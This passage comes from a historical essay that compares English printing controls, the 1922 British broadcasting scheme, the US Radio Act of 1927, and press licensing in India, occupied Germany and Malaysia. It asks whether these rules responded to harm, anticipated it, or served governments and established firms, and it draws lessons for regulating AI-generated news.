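This points to a more serious objection, already visible in the preamble to the 1662 Act. Heresy and sedition were the harms that mattered to rulers at the time. Tunstall acted after Lutheran books had arrived, and Henry, the Parliament of 1643 and Charles II all justified their controls by what had already been printed. On that reading, the controls of 1538, 1643 and 1662 were reactive. Even the Constitutions of Oxford responded to Lollard books, although those were manuscripts, and a rule counts as reactive only if it responds to harm from the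 same medium.

The authorities often punished disobedience rather than any effect on readers, as the Berthelet case shows, which weakens this objection. Rulers also changed their minds about what was harmful. In 1526 the bishops were trying to keep Tyndale's New Testament out of England. In May 1541 Henry ordered every parish church to have a Bible in English, and capped its price at ten shillings unbound. He continued to ban Tyndale's version, but English scripture in general was hardly a documented harm if the king made churches buy it fifteen years later.

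Charles II's claim about the rebellion is also hard to test. The timing gives it some support, since the old controls collapsed in 1641 and civil war broke out in 1642. But by then Charles I and Parliament had also quarrelled over taxes, religion and command of the army, and Charles II offered no evidence in his message that pamphlets had been decisive.

The ordinance of 1643 has the best claim to be a response to harm. Parliament passed it after a period in which printers had been free, and the "false" and "forged" papers it was meant to stop are closer to what people now fear from automated news than heresy is. But it restored earlier controls, so it does not show how press regulation began. The view that control came first is right about the timing of England's first rule. It fits the later rules less well, unless we exclude injuries that only a government or a church would recognise.

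### Radio "at the beginning"

British radio in 1922 is a clearer case because Kellaway, the Postmaster General, said he was acting early. On 3 April, a month before he announced his scheme, he told the House of Commons that having many broadcasters would produce a worse version of the American "chaos". He said the United States now had to do "what we are now doing at the beginning", which was to lay down "very drastic regulations".

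The Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904 covered receiving as well as transmitting, and it let the Postmaster General choose the conditions of a licence (Coase, *British Broadcasting*, 1950). The Post Office could therefore refuse permission for broadcasting before anyone in Britain had tried it.

In the summer of 1920 the Marconi Company transmitted speech and music from Chelmsford, including a recital by the soprano Nellie Melba. The Post Office used this power to stop the broadcasts because they interfered with other stations. Coase quotes an August 1920 newspaper report about a pilot crossing the Channel in thick fog who tried to get a weather report by radio and could hear only a concert. So Britain had some interference of its own, and the suspension could be seen as evidence that regulation follows harm. But in April 1922 Kellaway cited America rather than the Chelmsford broadcasts.

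By then the Post Office had allowed a little broadcasting again, under close control. Wireless societies representing 3,300 members had petitioned for it, and in February 1922 Marconi began broadcasting 15 minutes of speech and music a week from a hut near Chelmsford. In May the company opened an experimental station in London. At first the station was not allowed to play music, and its operator had to pause every seven minutes to listen for an official order to stop.

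### What was happening in America

The Post Office got its impression of American broadcasting mainly from F. J. Brown, an assistant secretary who spent the winter of 1921–22 there. Prosser (2018), in *Marconi Proposes*, compared what Brown and his colleagues told the British public with American records of the time. In a letter home in February, Brown wrote that American stations "certainly tend to interfere with one another". He also said that the speech and music were "quite clear" in a broadcast he heard on a set belonging to an engineer's son.

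Brown attended a radio conference that Herbert Hoover, the American commerce secretary, held in Washington from 27 February to 2 March 1922, and copied down Hoover's opening speech. Hoover used the phrase "frantic chaos" to describe what would happen if ten million people tried to use radio for private calls, as they used the telephone. He raised that idea only to dismiss it, and wanted radio kept for broadcasting. He also warned about the future, calling it "inconceivable" that the country should let such a service drown in "advertising chatter".

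Hoover used both phrases as predictions, but within about ten weeks they were being used in Britain as descriptions. *The Times* reported them accurately in April, after a briefing from Brown. On 8 May Sir Henry Norman, the MP who chaired the government's committee on wireless, used "frantic chaos" in the same paper to describe American radio as a whole. He also wrote that American broadcasters were sending out a "mass" of advertising chatter. The table compares the British statements with the record Prosser assembled.

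| Subject | What British officials said | The American record in 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stations | So many that the result was chaos | An official list of 378 government and commercial stations on 30 June, many probably on the air only briefly; a magazine in May counted just over 20 that broadcast "extensively" |
| Interference | Already widespread, with stations jamming one another | First report of one broadcasting station interfering with another in October, on one occasion in New York |
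| Advertising | A "mass" of it on the air | Little or none in spring; some businesses on the Pacific coast paid a station's costs and had their names mentioned; the first programme in airtime sold by a New York station went out on 28 August |

Prosser's evidence is stronger on advertising than on interference. A lack of published complaints does not prove that listeners could hear properly, particularly when most of them were new to radio and blamed their sets. Early transmitters drifted off their wavelengths. Fifteen stations in New York shared a single frequency, and in July they agreed to divide up the hours, which suggests they had been interfering with each other. The navy and *The New York Times* had also complained that a New York company sending private messages by radio telegraph was disrupting their communications. Hoover's department withdrew the company's licence, but a court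 ordered him to renew it.

British officials seem to have exaggerated a real problem. Brown came close to admitting this in May 1923, when he told a committee of inquiry that "chaos" might have been too strong a word, although experts had assured him that there was a good deal of it. His prediction was more accurate than his report. By the mid-1920s, American stations were interfering with one another's signals, and in 1927 Congress set up a commission to regulate them.

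### Marconi's single broadcaster

The Post Office had not planned for Britain to end up with one broadcaster. The meeting that led to it took place in London on 18 May 1922, when Sir Evelyn Murray, the head of the Post Office, met 39 people from the wireless trade. Historians thought no full account of the meeting survived until a transcript turned up in the Royal Mail archives. Twenty firms said they wanted licences, but the government was allowing stations in only eight cities. The firms spent much of the meeting discussing power, timetables and interference. Brown suggested that London might have four stations on its outskirts and Marconi's in the centre, so he evidently expected several broadcasters.

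Godfrey Isaacs, the managing director of Marconi, then estimated that each station would cost at least £50 a day to run. The manufacturers could afford this while they were selling plenty of receivers, but eventually everyone who wanted one would have one. He proposed that the licensed firms jointly own a separate company to run all the stations, and commit to it for two or three years.

Hugo Hirst of the British General Electric Company agreed, and suggested paying for programmes out of the ten shillings listeners paid for a receiving licence. Metropolitan-Vickers, a Manchester manufacturer, objected that programmes would get worse without competition. Isaacs replied that no station could work efficiently without Marconi's patents, and that he would make them available only to a single scheme.

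Prosser shows that the proposal for a single company came from Isaacs. Coase, an economist who wrote before the transcript was known, believed that the Post Office had made its preference for one clear at this meeting, but his explanation of what happened next still holds up. In June the manufacturers reported that they could not agree on one company. Kellaway was willing to license two groups but hoped for one, and in August the manufacturers agreed to form one. Post Office officials had long worried that if they chose among applicants, the losers would accuse them of favouritism. A single company open to every British manufacturer solved that problem. Coase concludes that the Post Office saw the monopoly as a solution to a problem of civil service administration. He thought the idea that it was better for listeners became official policy only later, although the transcript shows that some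 manufacturers were already talking about a public service.

The British Broadcasting Company went on the air on 14 November 1922, before its licence was ready. Negotiations with the press over news seem to have delayed the licence. Issued in January 1923, it allowed eight stations and required the company to provide programmes to the "reasonable satisfaction" of the Postmaster General. The company could broadcast only news obtained from four named agencies, including Reuters and the Press Association, or from another agency the Postmaster General approved. It needed his consent to accept payment for broadcasting messages. The government could make it transmit official notices, and could take over its stations in an emergency.

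### What the forecast could justify

The American report supported some of the scheme's rules much better than others. Two nearby stations on one wavelength can spoil each other's programmes, so the fear of interference was a good reason to limit the number of stations but not, as Coase points out, to have only one broadcaster. Two or more companies could have operated on separate wavelengths, and Kellaway was prepared to let them.

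The restriction on advertising had weaker support. Brown reported that Hoover's conference had recommended a ban on direct advertising, partly because wavelengths were scarce. He did not report that it had also recommended letting stations sell airtime under close observation, so Members of Parliament did not hear that the Americans were trying another way of paying for programmes. When six of the manufacturers met a week after Isaacs made his proposal, someone wrote "Leave alone for present" beside the item on advertising.

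The limits on news had nothing to do with interference. At the meeting in May, Murray said that the press and the news agencies were "extremely nervous" about broadcast news. The manufacturers objected that restrictions could throttle their industry, and one asked what would happen if the prime minister wanted to speak to the country during an election. The Post Office imposed the limits anyway, before Britain had a regular broadcasting service that could have misled anyone. These limits are the part of the British scheme most like a rule for automated news, but no official predicted, in the statements Prosser quotes, that broadcasters would spread false reports.

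A rule that anticipates harm is only as sound as the forecast or foreign report behind it, and each restriction needs its own justification. British officials had good reason to expect crowded airwaves, but they used that expectation to defend a much wider scheme. Legislators who want to restrict automated news because of trouble in another country could make the same mistake. They would need to know when and where the incidents happened, and whether the people they quote were describing past events or, like Hoover, warning of future ones.

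A time limit can help because it forces legislators to review the forecast. Both the 1662 Act and the first BBC licence had time limits. But a rule can be hard to undo even when its reasons turn out to be weak. By the time Brown conceded that "chaos" might have been an exaggeration, the company had been broadcasting for almost six months and manufacturers had invested in it. The restriction on advertising stayed and later became a central principle of the BBC.

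## The case that regulation served governments and incumbents

The British broadcasting scheme of 1922 suited several groups besides listeners. Wireless manufacturers gained a broadcaster that only they could own, newspapers and news agencies gained limits on broadcast news, and the Post Office no longer had to choose between applicants. Supporters of this account think gains like these explain most press and broadcasting rules, and that governments adopt rules that benefit themselves or established businesses, whether or not the medium has done much harm.

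Nearly every rule benefits somebody, so showing who benefited proves little. It is more useful to ask who requested the rule and whether the stated harm explains all of its clauses. Historians can answer both questions fairly well for the London book trade, and partly for American radio in the 1920s.

### How the Stationers got their monopoly

About two thirds of the people in the English printing trade between 1476 and 1535 were foreigners. Parliament encouraged them at first, but restricted them as English printers learned the craft. From 1523 foreign printers could take only English apprentices, and from 1529 they could not set up new presses. In 1534 Parliament made it an offence to buy a book retail from a foreigner, or to buy one bound abroad. It justified the law by saying that many of the king's subjects could now print as well as anyone overseas. Harvey cites Cyprian Blagden, a historian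 of the Stationers' Company, who believed that the Company had asked for this law.

The Company also wanted a royal charter. A draft went to a Church assembly in 1542 and then to Henry VIII, who did not grant it, perhaps because he thought the powers too wide. Mary I granted a charter on 4 May 1557. The concern stated in its preamble was seditious and heretical books, but its main effect was commercial. Only Company members and people with royal permission could now print in England. The Company's officers could search any printer's, binder's or bookseller's premises in the country and seize books that broke a statute or proclamation. Mary gave them no power to judge a book's contents before publication.

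Historians disagree about what the Crown wanted from the Stationers' charter. Colin Clair thought the charter suited both sides, because the Stationers wanted protection from competition and the Crown wanted control of the press. John Barnard sees the charter as a normal step in the life of a London craft guild. Harvey adds that a Crown eager to control printing would have granted it in 1542. But Mary, who was restoring Catholicism against a stream of Protestant books, had more reason than her father to want the Company's help.

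The Company kept a register of which member had the right to print each title. This right belonged to the publisher, not the author. The Crown separately granted patents, each giving one printer the sole right to print a book or a whole class of books. By the early 1580s eleven patentees controlled the most valuable titles, including the Bible, law books, almanacs and the ABCs used to teach reading.

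In August 1577 petitioners complained to the government that fewer than twelve patent holders were ruining almost 200 others in the trade. Five years later some rebels began printing the ABCs without permission. One of their leaders, John Wolfe of the Fishmongers' Company, reportedly told the Stationers that he would print all their books if he lacked work. In January 1584 the patent holders gave up some titles to benefit poorer members, and around the same time Wolfe made peace with them. He became an active member of the Stationers' Company and later helped it search for secret presses.

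### The Star Chamber decrees

Patent holders sued their rivals in Star Chamber, and the court's decree of 1586 came out of one of these lawsuits, although nobody has established which. The judges confined printing to London, apart from one press at each university, and banned new presses until the number of printers had fallen. When a place became free, the Stationers' Company would choose the new printer and a Church commission would approve the choice. The judges also required the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London to examine most books before printing, and made it an offence to infringe a patent or break the Company's rules.

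The penalties suggest that the judges worried more about presses than about particular books. A printer who concealed a press could go to prison for a year, while one who printed an unlicensed book faced six months. But a hidden press could print many seditious books, so the longer sentence may also have been meant to protect the government.

Licensing improved only temporarily. In 1585 fewer than a fifth of printed books appeared in the Company's register, and 16 per cent of the entries recorded official approval. In 1588 the archbishop appointed a panel to examine books, and by 1590 the share of entries with approval had reached 86 per cent. But by 1596 only about 15 per cent of printed books had both an entry and an approval. Clerks may not have recorded every approval, so these figures probably understate how many books officials had read.

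England's limit on the number of master printers began as a request from printers who wanted fewer competitors, though it looks like a precaution against sedition. In 1615 the master printers, who owned the presses, complained to Star Chamber about "the Multitude of presses that are erected among them", and the court limited the number of masters to twenty. It repeated that figure in 1637, and Parliament kept it in the Licensing Act of 1662.

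The 1637 decree followed a review of the trade's grievances that Sir John Lambe, a Church judge, had begun in 1634. Many of its 33 clauses would have done little to stop a seditious pamphlet. Haberdashers and ironmongers could no longer sell books unless they had served a seven-year apprenticeship in the book trade. Nobody could import books in English printed abroad. Each printer had to put up a £300 bond for good behaviour, which most could ill afford to lose. Other clauses obliged masters to hire unemployed journeymen, trained workers with no shop of their own, even when they did not need the help.

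Harvey concludes that most of the state's direct attempts to regulate printing were mainly about trade, and that the Company requested the two major decrees. He also notes that whenever the Crown asked the Company to help with censorship, the Crown gave it more powers or placed new limits on its competitors. That looks like an exchange in which each side got something it wanted.

His conclusion depends partly on what counts as a direct attempt. Henry VIII's licensing proclamation of 1538 was plainly about content, and in 1637 the judges extended licensing even to prefaces and dedications. The government also had harsher ways of dealing with the books it feared most, and these did not require a printing decree. In January 1584 it executed the printer William Carter for treason over a Catholic book, after the Company had helped trace the printing to him. In the 1630s it prosecuted critics of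 the bishops for sedition and had their ears cut off.

The third account therefore explains the timing of the decrees better than it explains all their provisions. Star Chamber acted in 1586 and 1615 because members of the trade had complained, and the Crown also used the 1586 decree to strengthen censorship. John Milton suspected a similar arrangement when Parliament restored licensing in 1643. A year later he accused Parliament of falling for the "fraud of some old patentees and monopolizers", according to *Privilege and Property*, a collection of essays on the history of copyright.

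### Cinar's lessons from the same period

Cinar covers English printing from the 1470s to the Statute of Anne, the copyright law of 1710, and finds four patterns. Authorities supported the press until it threatened their interests, then restricted it. Rules emerged as interest groups competed or formed alliances. Once groups had allied, only an outside upheaval could correct the resulting rules. Economic power mattered most in shaping the rules.

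He concludes from this that people could influence the rules only if they had both money and a direct stake in the technology, and that preventing monopoly and censorship required a wider range of participants. In McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), he says that today's technology giants likewise influence how governments regulate AI, and that a broad range of groups should take part.

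Some of the evidence does not fit well with his emphasis on money. In 1557 the Stationers' Company ranked 56th in wealth among 63 London companies, so it did not get its charter by being rich. It was useful to the Crown because its members knew where the presses were. The journeymen had even less money, but they also got some of what they wanted. Fifty-four of them petitioned in 1613 against masters who took on too many apprentices, and 24 years later the 1637 decree limited apprentices and guaranteed journeymen work. This suggests that poor groups could influence the rules, though slowly.

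Cinar is cautious about how far his lessons apply. He relies mainly on other historians' work and acknowledges that AI operates at a scale and speed with no historical parallel. His comparison is best read as a suggestion about whom to watch when governments write rules for AI, since he does not offer the history as a set of instructions.

### The stamp duty of 1712

After licensing ended in 1695, Parliament found another way to limit newspapers. From 1712 it taxed them at a penny per printed sheet, a halfpenny per half sheet and a shilling per advertisement. The same Act taxed soap, linen and playing cards, and was meant to support a state lottery of £1.8 million. Newspaper and pamphlet stamps raised only £5,536 in the first year.

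The newspaper stamp duty fell hardest on cheap papers, because a penny was a larger share of their price. Publications with government sponsorship were exempt, which suggests ministers wanted more than money. In 1819 Parliament extended the duty to cheap periodicals that commented on the news, and it kept the tax until 1855. A tax like this lets a government restrict the press without licensing anyone or proving that a newspaper has harmed a reader.

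### The road to the Radio Act of 1927

The American Radio Act of 1927 followed a real harm, interference between stations, but scholars disagree about why Congress acted. They largely agree about the order of events, which Hazlett (1990) sets out in most detail in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*.

By the end of 1922 the United States had 576 broadcasting stations, and most of them shared one wavelength. Hoover, the commerce secretary, began refusing licences. In February 1923 a federal appeals court ruled in the Intercity case, brought over his refusal to renew a New York telegraph company's licence, that the Radio Act of 1912 gave him no power to refuse one, although he could still choose a station's wavelength and hours.

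Hoover then spread the stations over about 70 channels. When these filled up, he stopped processing new applications, despite the ruling. Newcomers could still buy an existing station, because the department would transfer the licence to them. The *Chicago Tribune* bought one for $50,000 in 1924. In January 1926 the department told the Chicago Federation of Labor, a trade union body, that no channels were left. Morris Ernst, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, told Congress that the federation would have to pay $250,000 to get on the air.

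Zenith, a radio manufacturer, deliberately broadcast on a wavelength the department had not assigned to it, and in April 1926 another federal court found that Hoover had no power over wavelengths or hours either. Hoover could have appealed, since the two rulings conflicted. Instead he asked the acting attorney general, William Donovan, who advised on 8 July that the government had no such power. Hoover stopped enforcing the assignments. By December, according to one magazine, about 75 new stations had gone on the air and a similar number had changed wavelength.

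Some station owners went to court themselves. The *Chicago Tribune*, which owned the station WGN, sued Oak Leaves, a smaller station that had moved close to WGN's wavelength. On 17 November 1926 a county judge in Illinois sided with the *Tribune*. He reasoned that WGN had spent money and time building an audience on that wavelength, and that "priority of time creates a superiority in right". He ordered Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kilocycles away until a full hearing.

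In December both houses of Congress passed a resolution denying that anyone could own a wavelength and requiring broadcasters to sign away any such claim. On 23 February 1927 President Coolidge signed the Radio Act. It created a five-member Federal Radio Commission to issue temporary licences when it found that doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

### A mistake, a bargain or a fear of monopoly

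In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), Coase, the economist who had studied the BBC's monopoly, agreed that Congress wanted to prevent interference but argued that it didn't need a licensing commission to do so. The same piece of land can't be used to grow wheat and park cars at the same time, and the usual solution is to let someone own the land and sell it. Coase thought Congress could have done the same with wavelengths. In his view, lawmakers had treated scarcity as a special problem of radio, even though almost everything people buy is scarce, and nobody had seriously considered using prices.

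He relied heavily on how officials later explained the system. One of his main sources was a 1943 Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Felix Frankfurter compared radio regulation to traffic control. That opinion was written 16 years after the Act, so it is weak evidence of what lawmakers knew when they passed it.

Hazlett showed that lawmakers knew much more about private rights to wavelengths than Coase supposed. Senators had questioned officials about the trade in stations, and Senator James Couzens of Michigan objected that anyone who bought a station's equipment also got its channel. Wallace White, the congressman behind one of the competing radio bills, explained that courts had begun to recognise the first user's right to a wavelength, and that Congress had to deal with this. Lawmakers had therefore seen a form of private ownership working and rejected it.

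Hazlett argues that they rejected it because the alternative suited them and the large broadcasters. Broadcasters accepted public-interest licensing in return for government protection from new competitors, and members of Congress gained influence over a powerful medium. His best evidence comes from November 1925, before the Zenith ruling, when interference was under control. At an industry conference that month, broadcasters asked for an end to new licences and for a public-interest test that would take account of "existing stations". They also voted down a proposal to widen the broadcasting band, which would have increased the available frequencies by about half.

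The new commission gave the large stations much of what they had asked for. In April 1927 it refused to widen the band, saying this would inconvenience listeners, and that July it let the licences of 83 stations lapse. Educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933. A wider band would have reduced interference without removing so many stations, which suggests that interference was not the commission's only concern. But many listeners would have needed new receivers to hear the extra channels, so the commission's stated reason may have been sincere.

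Hazlett also argues that Hoover let the chaos of 1926 develop to force Congress to act. Hoover had said he would welcome a test case, and the ruling pleased his officials because they expected it to lead to legislation. He had held an industry conference every year since 1922, but he held none in 1926 and did not try to arrange a voluntary truce. This shows that he saw the advantage of disorder, but he had also received a legal opinion that he had to stop regulating, so he may have been obeying the law rather than carrying out a plan.

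The universities are harder for the bargain theory to explain, because they supported a public-interest test and then lost the most from it. Hazlett suggests, on evidence he calls preliminary, that their lobbyists gained from a system in which lobbying mattered, even though the universities did not. If the theory can explain both the groups that won and the groups that lost, it is hard to say what would count against it.

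Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, agree that Coase was wrong about what lawmakers knew but dispute that the Act was mainly a bargain. In the hearings and debates of 1924 to 1926, they found repeated warnings that a few owners could come to control political speech. In January 1926 Couzens asked whether one company could monopolise broadcasting in Chicago by buying up stations. The department's solicitor replied that there was no sign of this yet, but Couzens wanted Congress to prevent it. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas said that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, somebody could start new ones, but the number of radio stations was limited.

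Some clauses support this reading. Congress barred companies that unlawfully monopolised radio and kept broadcasting separate from the telephone and telegraph business, with AT&T in mind. It also banned foreigners from holding licences. Moss and Fein argue that this ban hurt existing stations by leaving them fewer possible buyers, but it also kept out foreign competitors, which weakens their argument. They also ask why politicians who wanted influence over business would have singled out radio.

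Speeches are uncertain evidence of motive. Independent stations also warned Congress about monopoly, and they had a commercial reason to do so. Johnson himself opposed the House bill because he thought it did too little to stop monopoly, so his speech does not necessarily reflect the majority's reasons. The results would also have disappointed anyone who hoped for a variety of voices. In 1928 the commission announced that there was "not room in the broadcast band for every school of thought", and it preferred stations with general programmes.

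Moss and Fein concede that their theory does not explain why regulators refused to widen the band, or why Congress regulated all users of radio rather than only broadcasters, and that Hazlett's explains both better. Hazlett (2014) replied in a sequel to his earlier article, this time about the Communications Act of 1934. He argued that Congress re-enacted the 1927 law in whole after seeing seven years of the commission's decisions, which suggested that it had wanted those results. The re-enactment is good evidence that lawmakers were content with the system by 1934, but weaker evidence of what they wanted in 1927, because legislators often leave an established system alone.

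Scholars also dispute how much the Oak Leaves case mattered. Charlotte Twight points out that Congress had begun moving towards a law months before the ruling. Hugh Aitken is more sympathetic to Hazlett. He admits that the argument relies heavily on one state court decision, but notes that people in the industry discussed it widely. The ruling probably explains the December resolution better than it explains the Act, since radio bills had been before Congress for years.

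The Act followed harm if Coase was right about its purpose, because stations were already interfering with one another, but it was largely anticipatory if Moss and Fein are right, because no company had yet monopolised the air. Senator Clarence Dill, one of its main sponsors, leaned towards the second view. "Chaos in the air will be righted as a matter of business," he wrote, adding that the problems of the future concerned him more. On Hazlett's reading, the interference gave the Act's supporters an opportunity to pass a law they already wanted.

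The evidence for a bargain is strongest on what the commission did and weakest on why members of Congress voted as they did. Some members probably supported the law because they sincerely feared monopoly, but large broadcasters could still benefit from it.

### What this account predicts for AI

If rules tend to serve established firms, we would expect large AI companies to welcome some regulation, particularly where compliance has a high fixed cost. A company with billions in revenue can pay for an annual audit, a licence application or a legal department, but a small news site may not be able to, even if it has never published anything false. Small publishers would leave the market or never enter it, while the large companies could truthfully say they had supported safety. The £300 bond of 1637 would have had a similar effect on poor printers.

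Established firms' support for a rule would not show that it was unnecessary. American stations were interfering with one another in 1926, and large broadcasters also gained from the remedy. A better sign that a rule protected established firms would be that it went further than the harm required, or that those firms had opposed a less burdensome remedy, as broadcasters did with the wider band.

The prediction also depends on what a rule makes expensive. A duty to have a person approve every item would cost little for a small site that published three stories a day, but would be close to impossible for a company whose assistant writes a different answer for each user. On this account, large AI companies should oppose such a duty while supporting audits and licences. Newspapers should favour the duty, because their editors already read what they print and their automated competitors would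 have to hire people to do the same.

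## What dated cases from several countries show

The British and American cases alone aren't enough to show which account is right, partly because the British broadcasting scheme of 1922 was a response to American radio. India, Germany, Malaysia and Rwanda had very different governments, so including them makes the test broader. These cases aren't fully independent either, because Britain introduced press controls in India and Malaya while it ruled them, and Allied officers wrote the rules for occupied Germany.

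### India: a catalogue and a precaution

India's early press controls were based on a forecast of harm. Lord Wellesley, the governor-general, imposed censorship in 1799 because he feared a French invasion, and Lord Hastings withdrew it in 1818, according to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. In 1835 Sir Charles Metcalfe, the acting governor-general, gave the press legal freedom. The government suspended that freedom in June 1857, a month after Indian soldiers began a large revolt against British rule. The Legislative Council of India's *Printing Presses Act, 1857* banned keeping a printing press without a licence. The Act covered papers in every language, and officials first used it against *The Friend of India*, a leading English-language paper.

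Ten years later the government passed a much milder law, the *Press and Registration of Books Act, 1867*. According to its official statement of reasons, scholars and officials in London wanted a catalogue of Indian books. The statement does not mention any harm that printers had done. A voluntary scheme in Bengal had attracted three applications in about nine months, and a catalogue that an editor compiled from newspaper notices was mostly wrong. The new law therefore required publishers to sell the government three copies of every book.

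The Act also regulated newspapers. Every book and paper had to carry the name of its printer and the place of printing. Anyone who kept a press had to declare it to a magistrate, and the printer and publisher of a newspaper also had to make a declaration. Magistrates had no express power to cancel a declaration until 1960, so this was registration rather than licensing.

The historian Robert Darnton, writing in The New York Review of Books, sees the Act as one of several attempts to restore order after the revolt of 1857, which had shown the British how little they understood the people they ruled. The statement of reasons partly supports him, because it says that a country's literature is an index of its people's opinions and that rulers need such an index. Officials circulated the catalogues confidentially. From 1871 the forms had a remarks column, where librarians summarised plots and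 noted passages that seemed seditious. By 1905 the catalogues covered about 200,000 titles.

Darnton found no trace of censorship before publication in the India Office's papers. He describes the system as surveillance without punishment until 1905, when the partition of Bengal set off nationalist protests. The police then raided bookshops and arrested authors, often looking for the kinds of books that librarians had been describing for decades. So a register that gave officials no power to refuse anyone later helped a government that wanted to suppress books. But even on Darnton's reading, the 1867 Act did not respond to harm from printing, since he says a new rifle cartridge triggered the revolt.

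The Vernacular Press Act of 1878 is harder to classify. Sir Alexander Arbuthnot introduced it to the Council of the Governor General of India on 14 March, and the council passed it at the same sitting. The council's *Abstract of the Proceedings* records that he called it preventive rather than penal, and "essentially a measure of precaution". He thought it better to pass such a law while the country was quiet than during a disturbance, when people would attribute it to panic.

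The Act applied only to publications in Indian and other "oriental" languages. With the local government's approval, a magistrate could make a printer or publisher sign a bond not to print anything likely to excite disaffection towards the government or hatred between races, castes or religions. The magistrate could also demand a deposit. If a paper printed such material, the local government could issue a public warning, and if the paper did it again, the government could seize the press and keep the deposit. A publisher could avoid the deposit by sending proofs to an official and printing nothing the official objected to. Appeals went to the governor-general's council, not to a court. Arbuthnot said trials would create excitement and make the accused editors look important.

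The council had plenty of evidence of hostile writing, but much less that anyone had acted on what they read. *The Indian Press 1870–1880*, a history of the period, counts 159 newspaper extracts that the government put before the council. In October 1878 Arbuthnot quoted with approval a Calcutta newspaper's forecast that the danger was "latent and harmless now" but likely to become serious in a future period of political excitement (Council of the Governor General of India, *Abstract of the Proceedings*, October 1878). English lawmakers in 1662, however, had treated disaffection towards the king as an injury in itself, and by that standard the articles had already done harm. Arbuthnot also said that some editors extorted money from Indian nobles and officials by threatening to attack them in print. That would be harm to private people, but he presented it as something the government was taking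 the opportunity to deal with.

William Gladstone, the former prime minister, attacked the Act in the House of Commons that July. He pointed out that Indian law already punished writing that excited disaffection, and that the minister in London had approved the new Act by telegram within a day of hearing about it. He also objected that a publisher could lawfully print an article in English but be ruined for printing it in translation. He had read the government's extracts and found some silly and others useful.

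The government hardly used its new powers. In September 1878 the Council of the Governor General of India heard that the minister in London had asked the government not to apply the clauses on submitting proofs. A month later Arbuthnot told the council that officials had started proceedings in only one province, by mistake, and had withdrawn them. Yet he also said that the Act had entirely stopped seditious writing. When the council repealed it in January 1882, one member, W. W. Hunter, reported that officials had used the repressive clauses only once, although at least 230 newspapers were subject to them (Council of the Governor General of India's *Abstract of the Proceedings* for 19 January). He thought the Penal Code was enough, and noted that its prison terms were many times longer than the Act's. Another member, Raja Siva Prasad, said that vernacular papers had been shifting responsibility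 by printing translations from English ones.

### Germany: licensing after a controlled press

The Allied rules for German newspapers are among the clearest examples of a reactive rule. On 12 May 1945, four days after Germany's surrender took effect, the Allies approved the Military Government of Germany's *Information Control Regulation No. 1* (1945). It required anyone publishing a newspaper, magazine, book or poster, or running a news agency or radio station, to have a licence from the military government. Printers could work only for licensed publishers.

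The Allies wanted to destroy the Nazi propaganda machine and permanently remove Nazis and militarists from the German media, according to SHAEF's *Manual for the Control of German Information Services* (1945), which staff at the Allied supreme headquarters had drafted the year before. The manual set out three phases. The Allies would first close every German information service, then run their own newspapers and radio stations while officers looked for Germans they could trust, and finally license and supervise those Germans. Officers were to suspect anyone who had supported nationalist and militarist parties before 1933, and anyone who had been successful under Hitler, whether or not they had joined the Nazi Party.

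Some officials wanted to go further. Elmer Davis, head of the US wartime information office, said in 1945 that even British and American newspapers should stay out of Germany indefinitely, because Germany was "a sick man" and could have only what the doctors prescribed. American newspapers protested, and Time reported that President Truman and General Eisenhower thought Davis was wrong.

The Americans had licensed 23 newspapers in their zone of Germany by the start of 1946 and 44 by the end of the year. The total eventually reached 57, according to Time, which called it a paradox to build a democratic press through rigid controls. The licensees knew the Americans would close their papers if they argued against democracy. Nelson (1966) writes in *United States occupation policy, and the establishment of a democratic newspaper press* that the occupiers hoped these papers would be a cornerstone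 of German democracy.

Licensing in the American zone ended in 1949, after about four years. In Bavaria the military government issued a general permission on 22 August, listed in the state's law gazette, the *Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt Nr. 21* (1949). Bavaria passed its own press law on 3 October, according to a later 1949 issue of the gazette. The British kept their controls a little longer. The Western powers also kept some power over the press. The Gisborne Herald's *Revival Of Nazi Press Will Be Barred* (1949) reported an official statement that they would step in if German authorities failed to protect a democratic press.

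This was a rare case of a government dismantling a licensing system soon after it had served its stated purpose. The Allies had unusual reasons to do so, since they were handing power back to Germans and had no domestic opponents in Germany to keep out of print. Even so, the system's purpose changed. According to the modern introduction to the SHAEF manual, as the Cold War began, officers paid less attention to former Nazis and excluded many socialists and other left-wingers.

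The German case also shows a problem with the idea that earlier regulation would have prevented the harm. Licensing can't protect the public from a harm that the licensing authority wants to cause. Germany's press was tightly regulated when it did the most damage. From late 1933, nobody could work as a newspaper editor without the regime's approval, and the propaganda ministry told editors what to print.

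### Malaysia: a riot and an older licence

Malaysia's press law grew out of the Printing Ordinance that the British introduced in 1948 to counter a Communist insurgency in what was then Malaya. According to Ishak (2019), in *Freedom to Publish in Malaysia*, every printing press needed a licence that its owner had to renew each year.

On 13 May 1969, three days after a general election, violence broke out in Kuala Lumpur, mainly between Malays and Chinese. The official death toll was 196. The government revised the country's printing press ordinance in 1971, and Parliament replaced it with the *Printing Presses and Publications Act 1984*, which received royal assent on 27 June of that year.

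A stricter press law followed riots in which hundreds of people had been killed or injured, but a rule is reactive only if it responds to harm from the medium it regulates. Ishak says only that the revision came after the riots, which doesn't show that newspapers had helped to cause them. The licensing system was also 23 years old by 1971. *Attacks on the Press 1999*, by the Committee to Protect Journalists, traces the 1984 Act to the British emergency, so the riots are hardly needed to explain it.

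In October 1987, during a wave of arrests under Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad, the Malaysian government suspended two daily papers, *The Star* and *Sin Chew Jit Poh*, and two weeklies (*A brief history of press freedom crackdown*, 2015, published by the opposition party DAP Malaysia). Human Rights Watch (2009) described the minister's power to grant or revoke a licence as "absolute" and not subject to court review. Another opposition party waited eight years for a licence for its paper, *Suara Keadilan*. Within months, the paper published an incorrect report, and the ministry asked the party to show why the paper should keep its licence.

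That last episode is relevant to debates about false news. The report was wrong, so the ministry could say it was protecting readers. A minister, not a judge, decided what should happen, so the ministry could also use the error against an opponent. An amendment that took effect in July 2012 ended the yearly renewals, but publishers still needed a licence.

### Rwanda: rules that nobody enforced

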